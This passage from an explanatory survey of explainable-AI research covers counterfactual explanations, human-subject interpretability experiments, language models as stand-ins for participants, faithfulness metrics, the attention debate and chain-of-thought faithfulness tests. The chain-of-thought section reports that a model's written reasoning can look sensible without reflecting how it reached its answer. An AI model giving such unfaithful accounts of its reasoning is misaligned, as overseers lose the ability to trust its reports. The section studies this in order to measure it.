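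In the small loan network, for instance, the derivative for account age holds for the applicant but not for a friend with two-year-old accounts and the same two late payments. If the friend reads the applicant's explanation and waits a year, the friend's score won't change.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ask what a feature's contribution is measured against. LIME's chart for the loan network changed depending on which account age was substituted for the applicant's, and they find it unclear how to choose this value. In Miller's terms, the substituted age is a foil, and the applicant isn't told what it is.

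They don't dismiss simplified models. Experts who know the limits of such a model can use it as a kit for making their own explanations, by asking what would happen if the data were different. They doubt that it is much use to the person whose loan the bank refused, and prefer methods that compute a contrast directly. One of these, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed, searches for a changed file c that solves

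arg min over c, max over λ: λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x).

Here x is the applicant's real file, f is the model's output, T is the output she wants and d measures how far the changed file is from the real one. The weight λ forces the output to reach T. The result is a statement like "with one late payment instead of two, you would have got the loan". Anyone with access to the model can check this statement by running the model on the changed file, so its truth doesn't depend on how well an approximation fits.

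Which approved file is nearest still depends on the choice of d. In the linear loan model, the applicant needs one more point. If d treats one late payment, one tenth of income and one year as equal steps, then removing a late payment or cutting debt by a tenth of income takes one step, and ageing the accounts takes two. A designer might instead divide each change by how much that feature usually varies among applicants. If the usual variation is one late payment, two tenths of income and five years, the distances become 1, 0.5 and 0.4. The nearest approved file is now the one with older accounts, and the bank tells her to wait two years. Mittelstadt and colleagues see this kind of relevance as the main worry about contrastive methods, since the person may not care about the one alternative they are given. They also warn that a dishonest explainer could choose an explanation that discourages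 people from objecting. For example, a bank could tell her something true about late payments to keep her from asking about postcodes.

### Does seeing the model help?

Psychological research suggests that short, relevant explanations should work well, but most of it measures which explanations people offer or prefer, not how well people work with a model. The best-known experiments on working with a model date from 2018 to 2020. They tested regressions, hand-written rules and small networks, so there is no good reason to expect their exact numbers to hold for explanations of current systems.

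*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants predicted the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two features or eight, and either saw its weights or didn't. Everybody saw the same facts about each apartment, and all four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

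People who saw the two-feature model and its weights were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict, so this version was the most interpretable by the standard of forward simulation. However, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. They reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is another reason not to judge explanations by what people say about them.

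The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who could see the weights were worse at correcting this mistake than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results, so New York's high prices did not explain them.

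In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they met the model and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises the estimate to $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The simple visible model again had no significant advantage over the complex hidden one. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse than others at correcting the overpriced apartments.

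Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model when they had no message, but the researchers found no significant difference when the message was shown.

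They describe the cause as information overload. That fits the eight-feature model, which did badly on several measures when its weights were visible, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are not much to take in. Perhaps people saw how the model arrived at the price and found it justified. The message would have helped in that case too, so the experiment can't tell us which account is right.

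This is strong evidence against the assumption that visible models automatically help people catch mistakes. It is much weaker evidence against transparency in general, since it covers one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not estate agents. The researchers had also read the model's weights to find apartments that would fool it. Transparency helped people who were looking for a fault and had time to look, but not people working through a list of prices.

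### What makes an explanation slow to use?

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest for readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who both worked on the study, had guessed earlier that the number of cognitive chunks in an explanation would matter. The study used sets of written rules for recommending either meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or decide whether changing one fact would change that answer.

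Suppose the bank has a rule that refuses people who have late payments and whose accounts are both few and new. It could spell this out in one long line, or first define "thin file" as few and new accounts and then refuse people with late payments and a thin file. Lage and colleagues varied the number of such concepts and whether the rules named them, as well as the length of the rules and how often conditions were repeated. The time costs below compare the medicine and the meal experiments:

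| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more concept | about 6 seconds in both |
| One more line | about 1 second in both |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 and 1.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 and 0.9 seconds, neither significant |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 13 and 8 seconds |

The last result surprised the researchers, since people often recommend breaking complicated reasoning into named parts. Looking up a definition may take longer than reading a long line. The result doesn't rule out putting "credit record" on the loan officers' list, because officers already know what a credit record is, whereas the participants had to learn every new term during the study.

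None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a task difficult probably took longer. They also kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the rest failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use the rules, and a rule set that slows them down might be too hard for others to use.

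The workers also rated the slower explanations as harder to use, but this may not show that ratings are a good measure of difficulty. They earned more per hour if they finished sooner, so they had a reason to dislike anything slow.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The methods were LIME, one that shows a rule, one that shows the most similar known case (a prototype), one that changes the input step by step until the prediction flips, and a combination of these four. They were used to explain two networks, one that predicted whether film reviews were positive and another that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

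The students first saw 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They reviewed the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted again. Because the explained examples were not the test cases, the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. The model was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer themselves. In a separate test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output after some of the words or facts in the input changed.

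Before seeing the explanations, the students answered correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and the prototypes raised accuracy on changed inputs by about 10 points, each give or take 9. Neither the individual methods nor their combination clearly helped with film reviews.

Even the two successes are uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 overlapping comparisons, and at their threshold, about one would count as a success even if no method worked. The study also had no group that went back to the examples without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gain, though the small changes for most methods suggest that practice had little effect. The study shows that these explanations did not bring a large, general benefit, but it is too small to show which of them were useless.

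In one case, the network gave a positive verdict to a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The test changed these words to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the verdict became negative. After reading the explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right. LIME had given each word a tiny weight, which suggested that no word mattered much. Under the rule, "bittersweet" was enough for a positive verdict, but the rule didn't cover reviews without that word. The explanations didn't show why the network preferred the original review to the altered one, which is what the students needed to know.

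The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings did not detectably predict whether they would get the next answer right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest link is possible, but the combined method got some of the best ratings and produced no clear improvement.

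### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments like these take months, and some researchers now use a language model in place of the person. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, did this for systems that had learned to play a survival game called Crafter. A language model reads an explanation of a system's behaviour and writes five predictions of what the system would do if some part of the situation were different. The researchers, not the language model, then check the predictions by changing the game accordingly and running the system. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that come true.

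They tested explanations of 41 game situations, and also had a language model rate how well written each one was:

| Source of the explanation | Fluency | Predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| A display of raw results from explanation tools | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| A language model without a set procedure for using the tools | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| A language model that checks its claims against the player first | 0.97 | 0.46 |

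The second row shows an extreme case of the problem with approval. The explanations are almost perfectly fluent, yet only about one prediction in seven is correct. No people took part, but readers who judged these texts by their fluency could easily be misled.

Kim and colleagues note that the language model standing in for a person may find a situation too hard to reason about, ask for an impossible change, or fall back on what it already knows about the game. Each explanation also generates its own test questions, so a cautious explanation can get easier ones. Familiar data make the test less reliable still, because a language model already knows, for example, that people with advanced degrees tend to earn more, and can predict an income model's output without learning anything from the explanation. Hase and Bansal had guarded against the same shortcut in people by including equal numbers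 of the model's right and wrong predictions.

A more basic limit is that a language model may not share the human weaknesses that matter. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated participants reproduced classic psychology experiments but were unrealistically accurate. That would be a serious defect here, because if the simulated participant always notices the third bathroom, the test won't show a designer that visible weights distract real people from it.

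Outside the study of explanations, direct comparisons of simulated and human participants give mixed results. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth, though they present this only as a case study. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete tasks with a chatbot, calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) collects attempts to validate such simulations. In one of the more encouraging attempts, people who led teams of AI agents well also tended to lead human teams well, with a correlation of 0.81, but the leaders themselves were not simulated.

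Simulated participants can still be useful before the real experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* has a language model answer a draft questionnaire as 50 different people, so that researchers can find questions that some groups would misread. Human participants then answer the final version. Before replacing humans in a test of explanations, researchers would have to show that simulated participants make the same mistakes as humans. They could run the apartment experiment on both groups with a different trap, because the language model's training data may describe the original one, which involved bathrooms.

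## Whether an explanation matches the model

An explanation can be convincing but unfaithful to the model. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that she changes jobs too often, and she might find this convincing even though the bank's model never used her employment history. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case as its example of an unfaithful explanation.

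Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. Many papers confused the two or didn't say which one they were testing, and Jacovi and Goldberg considered this dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

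### How to test for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg offer researchers five guidelines:

- Say whether you are testing faithfulness or plausibility.
- Don't ask people to judge the quality of the explanations.
- Don't score explanations against answers that people provided.
- Don't trust a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" until you have tested it.
- Don't treat better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness.

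Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Testing explanations against evidence marked by people has a similar flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of newsgroup posts relied on the word "Posting", but a person marking the evidence in those posts would mark words about religion. A test based on those marks would give LIME, their explanation method, a lower score for correctly identifying "Posting".

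The guideline about users is less obvious, so Jacovi and Goldberg defend it with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

The rule against human judgement is too strict if taken literally, since anyone can check a claim about the small loan network by hand. It is right about people who don't know how the model works, which includes most participants in most studies. A bank that only wants its officers to catch mistakes might reasonably choose the system with the random highlights. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people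 reach their goals, as a third property alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Without a formal definition of faithfulness, researchers tested for properties that they thought a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

| Assumption | Content | Evidence against an explanation method |
|---|---|---|
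| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning | It explains two such models differently, or its explanations lead to different decisions from the model's |
| Prediction | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | It gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs |
| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Deleting the parts it ranks highest barely changes the output |

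Jacovi and Goldberg set these out for debate and don't necessarily endorse them. Each one can fail even for a very small model.

In the earlier loan file, which lists the applicant's debt under two names, one model reads the first column and another reads the second. The models make the same predictions, but correct explanations of them would name different columns. Under the model assumption, a method that gives these correct explanations counts as unfaithful.

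The prediction assumption fails in the loan network. Two applicants each have two late payments and debt at 40% of income, but one has accounts 3.1 years old and the other 2.9. Their scores are −1.9 and −2. For the first applicant, the derivative for account age is 1 and the derivative for late payments is −2. For the second, they are 0 and −1, because one of the hidden units has switched off. Both sets of derivatives are correct, even though the applicants and their scores are nearly identical.

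Contributions in this network aren't independent either. Removing the original applicant's two late payments adds four points to her score if her debt is 40% of her income, but only two points if it is 20%. No single number for late payments is correct in both cases. A method can therefore give an accurate explanation and still fail one of these tests because the assumption is false for that model.

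### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was unfaithful, by finding a case where it failed. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding such cases. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. If one such input is enough to reject a method, researchers will reject every method.

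They wanted a graded standard that would let someone call a method faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. For example, while both units in the loan network stay active, each extra late payment subtracts exactly two points. A bank could give that explanation to the applicants it fits and withhold it from the others.

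Jacovi and Goldberg's standard is sensible, but they didn't say how to measure the degree of faithfulness or how much of it a judge or a borrower needs.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published the following year, also starts from the idea that explanations lose information, but reaches a much less forgiving conclusion. A black box, for Rudin, is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The argument goes like this:

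1. If an explanation were completely faithful to a black box, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
2. So any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs.
3. If people can't tell when the explanation is wrong, they can't trust it, and so they can't trust the black box either.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use models that are interpretable by design, because these provide their own explanations.

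Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, which means it is wrong one time in ten.

But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. The statement "with one late payment instead of two, the network would have approved this loan" is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network, including how it treats other applicants. Step 2 therefore doesn't hold for explanations in general. It holds for the kind Rudin mainly means, a second, simpler model that is supposed to copy most of the black box's behaviour.

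In a 2026 paper, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues seem to allow partial explanations. They write that an explanation must be consistent with the model "or with the specific behavioral property it targets".

Step 3 also needs some correction. The bank can run its simple copy and the real network on the same applicant and discard the explanation if the two disagree. This would catch the one explanation in ten that Rudin worries about, but not a copy that reaches the same answer as the network for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

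Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Their model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear copy could use race to make up for non-linear effects it can't represent, even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin would call such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

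Partial explanations are still open to the selective honesty that Mittelstadt and colleagues warned about. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, stayed longer in her job and asked for less money. It doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. Rudin also criticizes omissions, using an example in which saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. The maps may correctly show which pixels matter, but they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

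The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too strong, but Rudin's advice can hold without it. If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, there is little reason to accept the black box and then argue about its explanations. Rudin reports that readable models often do predict as well when the data consist of meaningful features, as in criminal justice or lending. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

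Complexity also causes problems that no explanation can fix. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will have at least one.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding problems in the data and correcting them. Rudin therefore denies that interpretability generally requires giving up accuracy.

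This advice is much harder to follow with language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems. Explanations made after training are often the only option for those systems, so researchers need a way to measure how faithful such explanations are to the model.

### Removing the highlighted words

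DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark with seven collections of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They also proposed two measures of faithfulness that don't use those marks. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer for text x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

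sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that the review "The acting is superb and moving" is positive, and the explanation highlights "superb" and "moving". The probability falls to 0.35 when those two words are removed and is 0.80 when only those words are kept.

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's confidence depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is confusingly named, since a lower score is better. A low score means the highlighted words are almost enough to produce the original answer.

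The two measures catch different mistakes. Suppose a longer review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the model's prediction. An explanation that highlights only "superb" will do well on sufficiency, perhaps 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. But its comprehensiveness might be only 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, because deleting "superb" leaves "wonderful", which the model also used and the explanation missed.

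An explanation could also score well by highlighting the whole review. Sufficiency would then be a perfect 0, and deleting everything would probably lower the model's confidence a lot. DeYoung and colleagues therefore control the explanation's length. For methods that score every word, they can take as many top-scoring words as people marked on average. They can also repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They report scores for randomly chosen words as a comparison.

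They call these measures a starting point and describe how best to measure faithfulness as an open question. One difficulty in the example is that deleting the highlighted words leaves "The acting is and", which the model probably never encountered anything like in training. Its confidence may have fallen because the important words were missing or because the remaining text was so strange.

### Retraining after deletion

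Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these two causes for images. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour, and repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
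3. For each of these percentages, train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

The new networks were trained on many images with missing pixels, so such images are no longer unusual inputs. If accuracy still falls sharply, the missing pixels probably contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting because accuracy varies slightly between training runs.

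Random deletion on ImageNet shows how much the strangeness matters:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random, original network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random, retrained networks | 63.53% |

After the deletion, a retrained network can still classify most of the images correctly from the remaining tenth of their pixels. Without retraining, the deletion would seem to have destroyed almost all the information in the images.

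The researchers also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining as they removed useless features, so this bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

They then tested common explanation methods on three large collections of photographs. Plain gradients and two popular refinements did worse than a random ranking, meaning that removing the pixels they ranked as most important reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. These methods also did no better than an edge filter that uses no information about the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two variants, one that squares the maps before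 averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

Plain deletion had made all these methods look as if they worked, so this result is a strong reason not to trust plain deletion on images. It is weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful, because ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this. Suppose the bank's network uses only the first debt column in the loan file that lists debt twice. A faithful explanation ranks that column first and the unused copy last. After the first column is deleted, a retrained network can use the copy and predict just as well, so ROAR gives the faithful explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues advise hiding inputs that the original model is known to ignore, but for a deep network, people usually need an explanation to find out which inputs it ignores.

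Retraining can also create new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation method correctly picks out a bird and someone paints it grey, the network may learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the grey patch. This could partly explain why some methods did worse than random deletion, which leaves no such outline.

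Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that altering finished saliency maps with general-purpose processing, which used neither the model nor the data, often improved their ROAR scores. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, such processing can't add information about the model. They traced the problem to a bias in favour of blurry maps, which they found on three image collections and in a variant of ROAR. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so the same bias may explain some of those two methods' success.

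ROAR is better at finding where the useful information in a dataset lies than at checking what one particular network does with it. To check a particular network without retraining, researchers can use control tests that Adebayo and colleagues proposed, such as randomising the network's weights and seeing whether the saliency map changes.

### Is attention an explanation?

Many networks that process text compute attention weights, which determine how much each word's internal representation contributes to the result. The weights add up to 1 and are easy to display as a heat map. They are also part of the model's calculation, so researchers often treated them as a built-in explanation of its predictions.

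In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention faithfully explains the predictions of networks that read a text in both directions. They reasoned that if it does, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention should produce different predictions.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of word importance, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither held consistently. The paper compared attention with gradients using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews the correlation averaged about 0.37, compared with 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Gradients agreed considerably better with the effect of deleting single words than attention agreed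 with either measure.

In one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that put most of it on "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

They suspected that the cause was the way these networks mix information between words. Suppose the representations of "waste", "of" and "time" all end up carrying the same negative signal, −2. Attention of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives

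0.8 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −2

and so does attention of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A heat map would highlight "waste" in one case and "time" in the other, though the difference has no effect on the prediction.

However, changing the attention did change the prediction when a few words revealed the answer, as in hospital notes about patients with diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked alternative attention weights separately for each text after training. A network computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the model, and nobody had shown that any single network would produce all those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could be one explanation without being the only one.

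They first gave every word equal attention weight. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the two news datasets because a network that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

Next, they trained new networks to copy the original network's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This worked, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with clearly different attention.

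Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context, to see whether the weights were any use elsewhere:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews (F1) | Diabetes notes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to have different attention | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original attention therefore contained useful information about which words matter that the alternative attention had mostly lost. On one of the four datasets, though, the alternative did just as well.

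Whether an explanation matches the model depends on what the explanation has to do. If it must be the only account compatible with the prediction, attention often fails, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". If it only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations doesn't matter. Jain and Wallace had partly conceded this, writing that some people may accept an explanation that is sufficient but not exhaustive.

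Jacovi and Goldberg connect the disagreement to their assumptions, saying that Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption. The specially trained networks are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, like the two loan models that use different debt columns. Each network may have attention that describes it correctly. The shuffling experiment is more direct because it changes the weights in the network that made the prediction. If the output barely moves, those particular weights weren't necessary for the prediction, but the word "waste" may still have been necessary.

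DeYoung and colleagues, who included Jain and Wallace, later compared attention with other methods on film reviews. The first column of results measures agreement with the words that people had marked as evidence:

| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
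| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with human marks, but LIME does better on both measures of faithfulness. A researcher who tested only against human marks would have ranked these methods in nearly the reverse of their order by faithfulness.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers were still debating attention as an explanation. Researchers in the debate mostly wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, and they usually had in mind a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods such as gradients and LIME are designed for that purpose, so the paper recommends studying them instead. This is good advice for anyone who wants a list of important words, but they still have to decide which saliency method to trust.

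### When methods and metrics disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that 84% had come across conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work. They developed a formal way to measure such disagreement and suggested that better evaluation metrics could help people tell which explanation was reliable.

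Unfortunately, the metrics disagree too. The clearest recent evidence concerns chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. This reasoning can look sensible without having much to do with how the model reached the answer. Researchers have several ways to test it:

- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer.
- **Adding a mistake:** insert an error into one step and let the model continue from there.
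- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols such as dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the first part and let the model continue.
- **Unlearning:** change the model's parameters so that it loses the knowledge used in one step.

If the reasoning is faithful, the model should become less confident in its original answer after any of these changes except paraphrasing, which should not change the answer.

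Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether a model that improves on one faithfulness test also improves on the others. They had a model write several chains of reasoning for each question and scored the chains with one test. They then trained the model towards the best-scoring chains, and in some runs also away from the worst, before scoring it on all the tests. They used three fairly small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic.

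Among the four tests that alter the text, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, one would expect about 36 in each set. The tests clearly overlap, but researchers can't assume that a gain on one means a gain on another.

Two of the tests, added mistakes and paraphrasing, seem to conflict. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because a model that learns to change its answer whenever its reasoning changes may also react to harmless rewording. Combining separately trained models raised most of the scores, but not the paraphrasing score. In the best combination, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while the paraphrasing score, which should be 0, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

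Training on the unlearning test improved the text-based scores more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the unlearning test as a training target. But these results show only that it agrees with the other tests, and the researchers accept that no metric can serve as a gold standard when nobody knows the model's true reasoning.

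In one of their examples, a model asked for a good way to improve health correctly chose a spa trip, but its reasoning said that spa trips might not do much for health. After training, it chose the same answer and explained that rest promotes health. The new reasoning fits the answer much better, but a reader can't tell from the text whether the model used that reasoning to choose the spa trip or only learned to write something more consistent.

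Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a model's own explanations to include as worked examples in its prompts. The metrics often disagreed, so the examples differed depending on which one was used. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations helped slightly on average, but whether it raised or lowered accuracy depended on the metric, the task and the model.

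Disagreement between metrics alone can't show which one is wrong, since they may measure different things and both be useful. A better check is to try the metrics on cases where researchers already know which explanation is faithful. According to Sun and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava did this by editing models to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains of reasoning, then checking whether each metric scored the faithful one higher.

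## Control tests and falsifiable claims

Researchers rarely know a model's reasoning in advance, so they usually can't check an explanation against it. They can nearly always run a control test instead, by applying the explanation method to a model that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. If the method gives much the same explanation for that network as for a trained one, its explanations can't reveal much about what the trained network learned.

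People often claim that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses. If the map for a photograph of a dog on a lawn highlights the dog, people conclude that the method works. If it highlights the grass, they may conclude that the network has learned a shortcut, as the husky classifier did with snow, and that the method successfully revealed it. Neither result counts against the method. The dog is also the most conspicuous thing in the photograph, so a program that outlined conspicuous objects would produce a map similar to the first one without using a network.

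To make the claim falsifiable, its author has to name a result that would refute it. If the map shows which parts of the input this network uses, it should change when someone scrambles the network's weights and stay the same when someone changes the data in a way that doesn't affect the network's output. Some popular methods failed the first test, and others failed the second.

### From an intuition to a hypothesis

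Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research*, argued that researchers relied too much on building intuition from individual examples, which had sometimes led to misleading conclusions and illusory progress. Their two main cases were saliency maps and studies of single neurons. They accepted intuition as a source of ideas, as long as researchers then turned those ideas into hypotheses and tried to refute them.

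Researchers had found neurons that responded mostly to one class of image, such as cats. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depended on these neurons by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it, although it had seemed natural to assume that networks relied on the selective ones.

Leavitt and Morcos grade hypotheses from very weak to strong. An invented claim about a cat neuron could move up such a scale like this:

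1. This neuron has something to do with cats.
2. This neuron is more active for pictures of cats than for other pictures.
3. Switching this neuron off makes the network worse at recognising cats.
4. Switching this neuron off lowers accuracy on cats by at least ten percentage points, which is more than for 95% of the other neurons in its layer, and changes accuracy on other animals by less than one point.

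Almost any result is compatible with the first claim. The second could turn out false, but even if it is true, the network might not use the neuron. The third is about what the network uses, but switching off almost any neuron may reduce accuracy slightly. The fourth could be wrong in several ways, and whoever makes it has to accept them before seeing the data.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared a trained network's saliency maps with those from the same network after they replaced its weights with random numbers. In one version of the test, they randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged.

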